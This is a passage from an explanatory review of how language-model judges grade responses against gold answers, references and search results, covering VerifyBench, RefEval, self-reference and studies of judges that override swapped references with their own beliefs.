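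Strong judges still do poorly on harder material. *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) tests whether judges can detect faults in the work of research agents, which search for evidence and write reports from it. The best scores were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Several of the most capable judges could spot a badly structured tool call fairly easily, but found it substantially harder to detect claims that the evidence did not support.

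## Judging a response against a gold answer

A gold answer saves the judge most of the reading that a faithfulness check requires. In the Harry Potter example, the judge compares the response with one name, "J. K. Rowling", and needs neither the document nor any knowledge of children's books. The comparison is easier when a question has one right answer, because the judge decides only whether the response means the same thing as the gold answer, which is called equivalence grading. When a user asks for a summary or a cover letter, the gold answer is one good answer among many. A response can differ from it in every sentence and still be better, so the judge can use it only as a guide to quality.

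A gold answer can be an answer key or only a guide, and the record looks the same either way, so the prompt has to state which it is. A judge that mistakes a guide for an answer key will mark down good writing for being different, while one that makes the opposite mistake may pass a fluent response with the wrong number in it.

### What counts as the same answer

Comparing two answers by matching words takes the least compute, but it fails in ordinary cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compares responses with gold answers using exact match, token F1 and a language model. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that appear in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response. If the gold answer is "J. K. Rowling", the response "Joanne Rowling" fails exact match and scores 0.4 on token F1, below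 the paper's threshold of 0.5. The response "J. K. Rowling did not write it" contradicts the gold answer but scores 0.6 and passes.

A judge model can correctly compare a response with a gold answer if its instructions define what counts as the same answer. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out such rules for 1,064 factual questions about local culture in 11 language groups. Its judge accepts an alias, a spelling variant or a transliteration if it clearly identifies the same thing, and fails a response that contradicts the gold answer or leaves it out. The researchers also made judging easier by requiring each question to have exactly one short answer that would not change over time.

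The benchmark separates wrong answers from non-answers, which a plain pass-or-fail grade would merge. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% of the questions correctly and 21.7% wrongly, and gave no committed answer to the rest. GPT-5.2 answered more questions correctly (44.5%) but got 51.4% wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore scores higher, 49.0 to 45.4, on the benchmark's main metric, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions.

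### One response under four sets of instructions

A school arithmetic problem from the test set in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the judgment of a response depends on the instructions. Zoe has picked five apples and six are still on the tree. The question asks for the difference between the two numbers, and the gold answer is 1. The response subtracts six from five and gives −1.

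The table applies four sets of instructions to this response. The first two are the rules from MSQA and the prompt from VerifyBench. The third is a prompt from *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), where models used it to grade exam and arithmetic answers. The fourth is RefEval, a prompt for choosing between two open-ended responses, from *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

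| Instructions | What the judge has to do | Verdict on "−1" |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Compare final results only, ignore units, symbols and form, and do not check the gold answer | Incorrect, according to a judge model; correct, according to human annotators |
| Chen and colleagues | Accept other names and spellings for the same thing, and fail contradictions | Incorrect, because −1 is another number and not another way to write 1 |
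| Lin and colleagues | Solve the problem first, then compare that solution with the gold answer and the response | Uncertain, because a judge that also subtracts six from five may accept it |
| Shi and colleagues | Prefer the response that is brief, accurate and close to the gold answer | Loses to "1" and probably beats "11" |

Only the verdicts in the first row come from an experiment, and the others come from reading the instructions. The judge in the first row was a gpt-oss model, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it reasoned that the two numbers differ in sign. The human annotators evidently thought that a difference between two quantities of apples has no sign. The instruction to ignore "symbols" could support either view.

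The prompts split differently over extra detail. The response "1 apple, and apples ripen in autumn" would pass under the VerifyBench and MSQA rules because it contains the right result. RefEval instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so the remark about autumn would count against the response.

These prompts differ both in how loosely the response may match the gold answer and in how far the judge should trust the gold answer, so a single scale from strict to lenient would conflate the two. The VerifyBench prompt allows a loose match but treats the gold answer as final. Lin and colleagues' prompt has the judge form its own opinion first. That could help if the gold answer is unreliable, but if it is reliable, the judge may override it by mistake.

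Hedged answers are hard to grade under any of these rules. In one VerifyBench item, several lions are yellow, Lily is a lion, and the question is what colour Lily is. The gold answer is yellow. The response was that yellow is possible but not stated in the text. The gpt-oss judge failed this response and the annotators passed it. On a similar item about a frog, the annotators failed a response that named no colour. On a third item, a yes-or-no question with the gold answer "no", they passed a response whose final answer was "No", with the explanation that the text did not give enough information, so the "No" may not have been an answer to the question. A category for non-committal answers, like the one in MSQA, would probably suit the first and third cases better than pass or fail.

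### VerifyBench

A judge that returns only correct or incorrect is a verifier. Developers often use verifiers to supply the reward when they train models to reason, so Yan and colleagues built a test for them. They collected questions with gold answers from 41 sources in general reasoning, logic and mathematics, and sorted the questions by whether the answer was a number, a mathematical expression, a multiple-choice selection or a string of text. They excluded proofs and open-ended questions. 22 models each answered 8,000 of the questions, and the researchers selected responses for at least two people to check. The final test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing scores 50%.

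VerifyBench-Hard came from a larger pool of about 1.45 million responses. Five strong judges graded them, and the researchers looked for cases where the judges split three to two. After human annotation, 1,000 cases remained, with 291 correct responses and 709 incorrect ones.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The middle column shows the result when the prompt contained no gold answer.

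| Verifier | VerifyBench | Without the gold answer | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | – | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | – | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 55.4 | 33.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained for verification) | 92.6 | – | 87.9 |
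| xVerify-0.5B (trained for verification) | 82.5 | – | 78.1 |
| math-verify (a program with fixed rules) | 67.0 | – | 76.0 |
| Answering "incorrect" every time | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |

We added the last row, which shows the score from marking every response wrong without reading it. On the hard set, GPT-4o's 72.6 is less than 2 points above that baseline, and several capable models fall below it. This is partly due to how the researchers chose the cases. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B were among the five judges whose disagreements defined the set. At most three of the five could be right on any case, so the five judges' average accuracy had to be about 60% or lower, regardless of their general ability. The program math-verify probably benefits from the set's imbalance, because it tends to reject what it cannot match and most responses in the set are wrong.

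Many of the remaining errors on the standard set come from failing to judge correctly whether two answers are equivalent. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values, where the order usually doesn't matter. Its accuracy on equations was 78.1%, because equivalent equations can look very different until they are simplified. Differences that don't matter can also hide a real error. In one hard case, a model had to sort 19 words alphabetically. Its list had stray capital letters, which don't matter, but it also left out two words.

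Some of the judges' apparent errors may be annotators' mistakes. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a gpt-oss judge accepted √((3+√5)/2) as equal to the gold answer (√5+1)/2, but the human annotators marked the response incorrect. The two are equal, because (√5+1)/2 squared is (6+2√5)/4, or (3+√5)/2. Once judges score 96%, a few wrong labels can obscure the differences between them. The annotators of the standard set, unlike those of the hard set, also saw a model's provisional labels while they worked, which may have biased their decisions towards the model's.

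Removing the gold answer lowered the scores of 11 of the 12 models tested by 5.6 to 19 percentage points. The other model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% either way. For Qwen3-32B, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 4.2% to 21.1%. Without a gold answer, the judge has to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than comparing two answers. The prompt without a gold answer also lacked the rules about units and form, but their absence is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

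Verifiers that are more accurate on VerifyBench also seem to work better as a source of reward in training. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems several times, using a different verifier for the reward in each run. The more accurate verifiers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, produced clear gains on three mathematics tests, while weaker ones could leave the model worse than before.

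### A gold answer as a guide to quality

Shi and colleagues studied the other use of a gold answer, as an example of a good response rather than the only right one. They used 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had picked the better response in each pair. The tasks included following instructions, conversation and summarising to a specification. The judges were eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the references, so they were not gold answers in the strict sense. Accuracy is averaged over both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 50%, and the figures aren't comparable with the consistent accuracies in the previous section.

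The table shows the average over the judges for all five datasets and for the hardest one, LLMBar-Adversarial. In that dataset, the worse response has an engaging tone or attractive formatting but doesn't do what the user asked.

| Prompt | Reference | All five datasets | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's plain prompt | none | 72.3 | 61.7 |
| LLMBar's prompt with a reference | the judge's own answer | 73.3 | 66.7 |
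| LLMBar's prompt with a reference | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0 | 66.3 |
| HREF's plain prompt | none | 72.5 | 54.0 |
| HREF's prompt with a reference | GPT-4o's answer | 74.8 | 62.3 |
| Shi and colleagues' plain prompt | none | 73.7 | 67.8 |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's answer | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1 | 74.9 |

The prompts from two earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF, give the judge a reference but little guidance on how to use it, and with them the reference added about 2 points. The RefEval prompt presents the reference as factually correct and instructs the judge to check each response's facts against it and to assess how closely the response matches the reference's way of meeting the request. With these instructions, the average rose to 79.1%.

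Part of RefEval's 6.8-point gain over LLMBar's plain prompt comes from its general advice about precision and brevity rather than from the reference. The researchers' own plain prompt, which has the same advice but no reference, reached 73.7%. That leaves 5.4 points for the reference and the instructions on using it. Their share is smaller when the paper's separate scores for the 11 judges are averaged, at 4.2 points of a total gain of 8.0. The reference and its instructions therefore account for between half and four fifths of the improvement.

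RefEval helped the weakest judges most. Llama-3-8B went from 60.1% with LLMBar's plain prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, and Mistral-7B from 47.0% to 69.6%. Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly better with the researchers' own plain prompt (83.3%) than with RefEval (82.4%). The gains were also larger on some tasks than others. They were large on LLMBar-Adversarial, where a reference shows the judge what the user actually asked for, and small on MT-Bench's conversations, where RefEval scored 76.7% and HREF's plain prompt 76.5%.

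RefMatch has the judge pick the response that is more similar to the reference in meaning and style, which comes close to treating the reference as an answer key. Weaker judges did well with it, but GPT-4o, judging with references it had written itself, scored 84.6% with RefMatch, compared with 86.9% with LLMBar's plain prompt and 87.6% with RefEval. A plausible explanation is that a weak judge's own opinion is less reliable than similarity to a good answer, while a strong judge ignores its own useful judgment when it only measures similarity.

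GPT-4o's own references therefore helped it by less than 1 point. Shi and colleagues had an expert improve some of the references for LLMBar-Adversarial to see whether better ones would help more.

| Judge | No reference | RefEval, GPT-4o's references | RefEval, some references edited by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
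| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

The paper describes these references as human-written, but the expert, one of the researchers, revised GPT-4o's text, and only in 23 of the 319 cases. The expert saw neither the competing responses nor the correct verdict, which is a good precaution. But GPT-4o had judged all 23 cases wrongly, so its score there could hardly fall. Its gain of 1.6 points is about five cases. The similar gains of the other three judges are better evidence, because the cases were not selected for those judges' mistakes, although strong models often fail on the same items.

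An open-ended request has several acceptable answers, so it makes sense to give the judge several references. How the judge receives them affects its accuracy. On four of the datasets, RefEval with a single reference reached 78.2%. Showing the judge three references in one prompt gave 76.2% when it had to weigh them together and 74.8% when it had to find the best match, though those prompts also differed from RefEval in other ways. Judging the pair once with each reference and taking a majority vote gave 78.9%. The gains from adding references shrink quickly. In a test on all five datasets, accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

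References also helped when the judges supplied the training signal. Shi and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate reference answers that DeepSeek-V3 had written for 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40. The model then wrote five new responses to each instruction, compared them in pairs, and was trained to prefer its best response over its worst. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compares responses with GPT-4's own, imitation alone scored 53.9. Adding the self-judging step raised the score to 67.5 without references and to 73.1 with them. Replacing the self-judge with a dedicated reward model of the same size gave 73.9. Replacing it with ROUGE, a metric that counts words shared with the reference, gave only 56.4, so most of the benefit depended on a judge that could interpret the references. AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model, so some of the gain could reflect a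 style that such judges score highly.

### When nobody has written a gold answer

Gold answers are expensive, and many questions have none. The easiest substitute is a reference from a stronger model, which Shi and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Weaker models can also provide useful references, up to a point. On four datasets, Llama-3.1-70B as the judge scored 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter model, 83.4% with references from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% with no references. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model's references barely helped the judge, but they did no harm.

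If no stronger model is available, the judge can write the reference itself. Lin and colleagues found that this can help even though it gives the judge no new information, because judges often fail to use knowledge they already have. In their study, 11 models answered questions and then graded three weaker models' answers to the same questions. With an ordinary prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, all of the judges passed too many answers. On average, the share they passed was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

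To measure how far a verdict depends on the judge's own knowledge, the researchers recorded three facts about each question: whether the judge answered it correctly (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the answer under review was correct (A). A plain correlation between G and J is misleading. Easy questions make the reviewed answer more likely to be correct, and a generous judge is usually right about correct answers. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of A:

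r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

With the ordinary prompt, the result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, so knowing the answer had surprisingly little effect on the verdict. When the prompt gave the judge's own answer as the reference, the result exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

A high correlation helps only if the judge's own answers are good. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, self-reference raised judges' F1 scores for catching wrong answers (1 is perfect) from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97 when the judges knew the right answer. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its grading got worse. Overall, self-reference beat the ordinary prompt only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

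Simple arithmetic shows where the danger lies. Suppose the judge answers a share *p* of the questions correctly and passes a response exactly when it matches the judge's own answer. Let *q* be the share of responses that are correct, and *c* the chance that a wrong response repeats the judge's wrong answer. If these are independent, the share of right verdicts is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*).

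When the judge's own answer is correct, all its verdicts are right. When its answer is wrong, it fails every correct response and gives the right verdict only on wrong responses that differ from its answer. If 70% of responses are correct (*q* = 0.7) and 20% of wrong responses match the judge's wrong answer (*c* = 0.2), a judge that answers 80% of questions correctly gives the right verdict 85% of the time. A judge that answers half of them correctly gives the right verdict 62% of the time, which is worse than the 70% it would get by passing every response.

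Search results are a third substitute, and unlike the judge's own answer, they can add knowledge the judge lacks. In Badshah and colleagues' system, the judge first gives a verdict from parametric knowledge alone. The system measures the judge's uncertainty using the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge receives the top three results of a web search for the question and tries again, abstaining if its uncertainty is still too high by a second threshold. The task after the search resembles the one in the previous section, except that the system under test never saw the documents.

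The developer chooses an acceptable error rate among the verdicts the system gives, and the system sets its thresholds using cases where the right verdict is known. Because a low error count on those cases could be luck, the researchers use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate, which is exact for small samples. If a pair of thresholds gives 100 verdicts with 5 errors, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 10%. To meet a 5% target, a pair with no errors needs at least 59 verdicts. The system picks the pair that gives the most verdicts among those whose bound meets the target. Strictly, the bound holds for a pair fixed in advance, not for one chosen by searching over many, so the researchers also report a more conservative version. In the experiments, the average error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration.

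Search increased the share of cases that received a verdict. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the judge Qwen3-8B could grade 7% of its own answers on the dataset Natural Questions without search and 82% with it. For answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the shares were 22% and 47%. An error rate of 20% is high if the verdicts are meant to replace a gold answer, but stricter limits removed most of the benefit of search. With a permitted error rate of 5%, none of the four judges gave a verdict on more than 2% of cases from Natural Questions or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Stronger judges might do better, since these had only 4 to 14 billion parameters.

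The method still needs some gold answers. Setting the thresholds requires known verdicts, and in the main experiments a 7-billion-parameter model produced these by comparing each response with a gold answer. The calibration set had about 1,000 such cases for each dataset. The guarantee is therefore about agreement with that model, including its mistakes. The method makes it possible to use a limited supply of gold answers to judge responses to a larger set of similar questions. The thresholds seem fairly durable. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates still met their targets.

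### What a wrong reference costs

Substitute references are sometimes wrong, and so are some gold answers. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues examined how much reference quality matters, using 1,200 model responses that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Judges agreed well with people overall but struggled on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a correct reference written by a person largely fixed this. For grading correctness, a better reference can matter more than a much better judge, since the small model Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with people better than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

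This seems to conflict with the finding that even references written by a 7-billion-parameter model did not hurt Llama-3.1-70B's performance. The results probably differ because the tasks are different. When a judge uses a reference as a guide for comparing two responses, a false sentence in it matters only if the responses differ on that point, and the judge has other grounds for choosing. In equivalence grading, the judge has only the gold answer to go by, so if that answer is wrong and the judge follows it, every correct response fails.

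The VerifyBench scores allow a rough estimate of how many wrong gold answers a developer could tolerate. Qwen3-32B was right 95.8% of the time with gold answers and 78.9% without them. Suppose that some of the gold answers were wrong, that the judge always followed them, and that a fifth of the incorrect responses to those questions repeated the error. Half of the responses in VerifyBench are correct, and on those questions the judge would fail all of them. It would also pass the incorrect responses that repeated the error, so it would be right in only 40% of those cases. Its overall accuracy would fall below 78.9% once about 30% of the gold answers were wrong. This is only a guide, because real errors aren't random. They cluster on hard questions, where the judge would also do badly without a gold answer, and this raises the limit. But when a model wrote the gold answer, other models are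 more likely to repeat its mistake, which lowers the limit.

Average accuracy also understates the harm from wrong gold answers, because the resulting errors fall mainly on good responses. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and a worse system that shares the errors can overtake it. Training would reward the model for reproducing the errors. Human effort is most valuable on questions the judge cannot answer, because there it is least able to notice a bad reference or judge correctly without one. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as revising 7% of the references improved all four judges. But they chose which references to revise by looking at which verdicts were wrong, and a developer without labels would need another way to find them.

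## When the evidence contradicts what the judge believes

A judge that grades against a gold answer can rely on either the gold answer in its prompt or its own parametric knowledge. When the two disagree, the instructions give priority to the gold answer, but judge models often go by their own knowledge anyway. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade answers to school problems and had to add "do not question the ground truth answer" to the prompt, because without that line the judge disputed the problem instead of grading the answer.

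A context can also contradict what the judge believes, as did the document that named the wrong author of Harry Potter. Researchers call this context-memory conflict. A judge's "belief" just means the answer it would give if nobody supplied one.

### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts on purpose in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (a set of science questions) and 452 from FreshQA, and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name for another's. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which the researchers kept only if none of the 13 judges tested judged it correct.

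GPT-4o then wrote two responses to each question, one giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. Pairing each response with each reference gives four cases. One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the random swap is Bing Russell, an actor.

| Reference | Response names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | Shere Khan | correct |
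| Shere Khan (original) | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Bing Russell | correct |

The right verdict depends only on whether the response matches the reference. For *N* questions, accuracy with reference *a* is

ACC<sup>*a*</sup> = (1 / 2*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*b*</sub> 1[*ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*a,b*</sup> = *y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*a,b*</sup>]

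where *a* and *b* say whether the reference and the response are original (*o*) or swapped (*s*), *ŷ* is the judge's verdict, *y* is the right verdict, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. The Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap is the difference ACC<sup>*o*</sup> − ACC<sup>*s*</sup>. A judge that follows the reference perfectly has a gap of 0. One that ignores the reference and grades by the truth gets everything right with the original references and everything wrong with the swapped ones, so its gap is 100 points.

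The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns split up the accuracy with swapped references.

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Gap | Matching responses passed | Original answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 59.8 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 57.6 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
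| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 44.3 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it rejected about 86% of the responses whether or not they matched the swapped reference. It behaved as if a response had to be both true and in agreement with the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false. By contrast, Qwen-3-4B with thinking passed nearly all the matching responses but failed only 24% of the original answers, as if either truth or agreement were enough. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the reference, since they were wrong more often than right on both kinds of response.

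These patterns would distort a benchmark in different ways. On questions where the judge disputes the reference, GPT-4o's pattern lowers the score of every system, while that of the small thinking model raises the score of any system that gives either answer. The gap alone hides this, because the two judges' gaps differ by less than 9 points. (The breakdown by case also implies an accuracy of 97.0% for GPT-4o with original references, not 98.5%, but that hardly matters next to a gap of this size.)

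Random swaps are a somewhat artificial test, because a careful human who found "Bing Russell" in the answer key might also suspect a mix-up in the data. Plausible swaps mostly avoid this problem, and they produced smaller gaps. GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 92.0% to 78.8%. Some of the effect of random swaps may therefore come from how strange the references look, but much of it remains when the references are plausible.

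### Stronger beliefs, larger gaps

Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes the failures. The gap was larger on SciQ, which asks about settled science, than on PopQA (59.8 versus 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B with random swaps). On FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change, the gap was low for fast-changing facts, since little of what a model learned about them in training can still be reliable, and larger for stable ones.

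Every judge also had a larger gap when the substituted name was famous. Where the answer was a person, Lee and colleagues swapped in one of the 50 most-viewed or one of the 50 least-viewed people in PopQA. A model's training data contains a lot about Dwayne Johnson, enough to contradict the claim that he played the Elephant Man, but little that would contradict the same claim about an obscure person.

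The researchers also tried references that matched the judge's beliefs. For questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, they used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly vanished. This shows that judges can compare a response with a changed reference, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the failures.

This result is weaker evidence about belief than it first appears. On these questions, the *original* reference contradicts the judge. If conflict with belief always caused failures, accuracy should have been poor with the original references and good with the swapped ones, making the gap strongly negative instead of zero. The judge probably doesn't know these questions well, so it accepts either reference. Some of the disagreements are also slight, such as one where the original reference was "separationism"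 and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". Together, the results fit a judge that overrides the reference when it is confident, not merely when it disagrees.

### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference, along with three other changes to the prompt. The table shows the gap in points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
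|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference, not outside knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples that include swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason step by step, majority of several samples | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The firmer instruction states that the reference may differ from the judge's own knowledge. It helped in every column but left a 34-point gap on SciQ. Worked examples helped little, even though they showed the judge how to grade against a false reference.

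Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 with random swaps and narrowed it with plausible ones. With random swaps, reasoning did serious harm only on science questions, although Lee and colleagues describe the difference between the two types of swap as general. It made GPT-4o only slightly worse on NQ-Open (37.3 to 40.3) and FreshQA (32.8 to 35.0), and much better on PopQA.

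The judge's written reasoning shows how reasoning can make its verdicts worse. In the Mowgli example, both the reference and the response were Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the response repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan. It then marked the response incorrect. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge appealed to outside knowledge. Because they selected only cases with this failure, the count doesn't show how often reasoning backfires. But it does suggest that a judge told to reason may consider the question itself instead of comparing the response with the reference.

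The choice of standard prompt also matters. The main experiments used a widely used grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. With another prompt, taken from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 74.3 points, larger than with any of the attempted remedies.

### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable, but their figures support the narrower claim that more parameters alone don't help. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the SciQ gap with random swaps rose from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion.

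GPT-5 is a clear exception to the broader claim, with a gap of at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either type of swap. Qwen-3-30B is another, because thinking cut its gap on SciQ from 49.3 points to 13.8. Thinking helped Qwen-3-4B much less (44.3 to 40.0), so narrowing the gap apparently takes some ability as well as a chance to reason. GPT-4o, by contrast, did worse on the same questions when asked to reason. The thinking models were trained to reason, which may teach a model to keep track of the task as well as the facts, although the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

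In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions using only a given passage. GPT-5.2, included in a later version of the paper, was about 31 points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. When the model was instead told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, contradictions also lowered its accuracy, from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction.

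They infer that newer models may make worse judges, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge. They used GPT-4o, on 50 examples, and instructed it not to check facts. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.79, against 0.90 between the humans. That fits what Lee and colleagues found for the same model. For more capable judges, GPT-5's results on grading are better evidence than GPT-5.2's results on answering questions. Checking whether a response gives the answer "Bing Russell" is much easier than working out an answer from a passage one has reason to doubt.

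This conflict also arises when newer judges score faithfulness. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn short records of Czech and Slovak facts into sentences. They left some records true and made others false by swapping names, places or dates. If a record dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, a faithful sentence must repeat that date, and one that gives the true year, 1620, is unfaithful.

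On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge Kimi K3 scored sentences from false records an average of 0.05 points lower than those from true ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same sentences, and its difference was 0.18. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek could have blamed the models that wrote the sentences for a bias that came largely from the judge. Even Kimi favored true content somewhat more than people did. On a sample that the researchers scored by hand, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true records and 0.16 for false ones.

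These effects are small compared with the gaps on SciQ, perhaps partly because the researchers chose local facts that models were unlikely to know well. Telling the judge which records were false didn't help. Kimi's scores barely changed, and DeepSeek's agreement with human scores fell from 0.59 to 0.50 (weighted kappa).

### Judges that follow bad evidence

If confidence makes a judge override its evidence, a judge with no opinion should follow whatever evidence it is given. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a tool, such as the ID of a rental car. A judge could not have learned such an ID in training. The study gave four judges a reference that stated the expected value and its source, then changed only the value to a wrong one.

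On two benchmarks, where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the judges largely followed the changed reference. The share of correct values they accepted fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and the share of wrong values they accepted rose by 20 to 58. On a third benchmark, where researchers generated the wrong values by rule, the judges accepted at most 11% of them without a reference, and a reference that named the wrong value raised acceptance by at most 20 points. The judges followed the reference less when they already had grounds to reject the value.

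A judge can even follow a bad record when the evidence against it is in the same prompt. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The prompt included the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards but did not state that one had replaced the other. They then added a line from an incomplete amendment record, listing the old standard as still in force.

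| Judge | Outdated citations found from the texts (of 24) | With the faulty record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Trusting the record was defensible, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. But the judges hardly ever mentioned the conflict, and they made no comment on most of the missed citations.

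The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the record alone, Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the warning added, Gemini flagged 6 and GPT-5.5 flagged 8, the same numbers as without any record. So they seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, instead of weighing the two in each case.

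### Following the reference or disputing it

Lee and colleagues say that a judge should follow the reference even when it thinks the reference is wrong. The main argument is that a score then has a fixed meaning. "80% correct" means that 80% of responses agreed with a particular answer key, which anyone can inspect. If the judge overrides some of the answers without reporting it, part of the real key is hidden inside the judge and changes when someone replaces the judge. Systems that share the judge's beliefs also gain an unfair advantage.

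The judge's belief may also be out of date. This is a particular danger when a fact was stable for decades and changed recently, because the judge is likely to be confident about the old version. And some tests use false answers on purpose, to see whether a system follows the material it was given.

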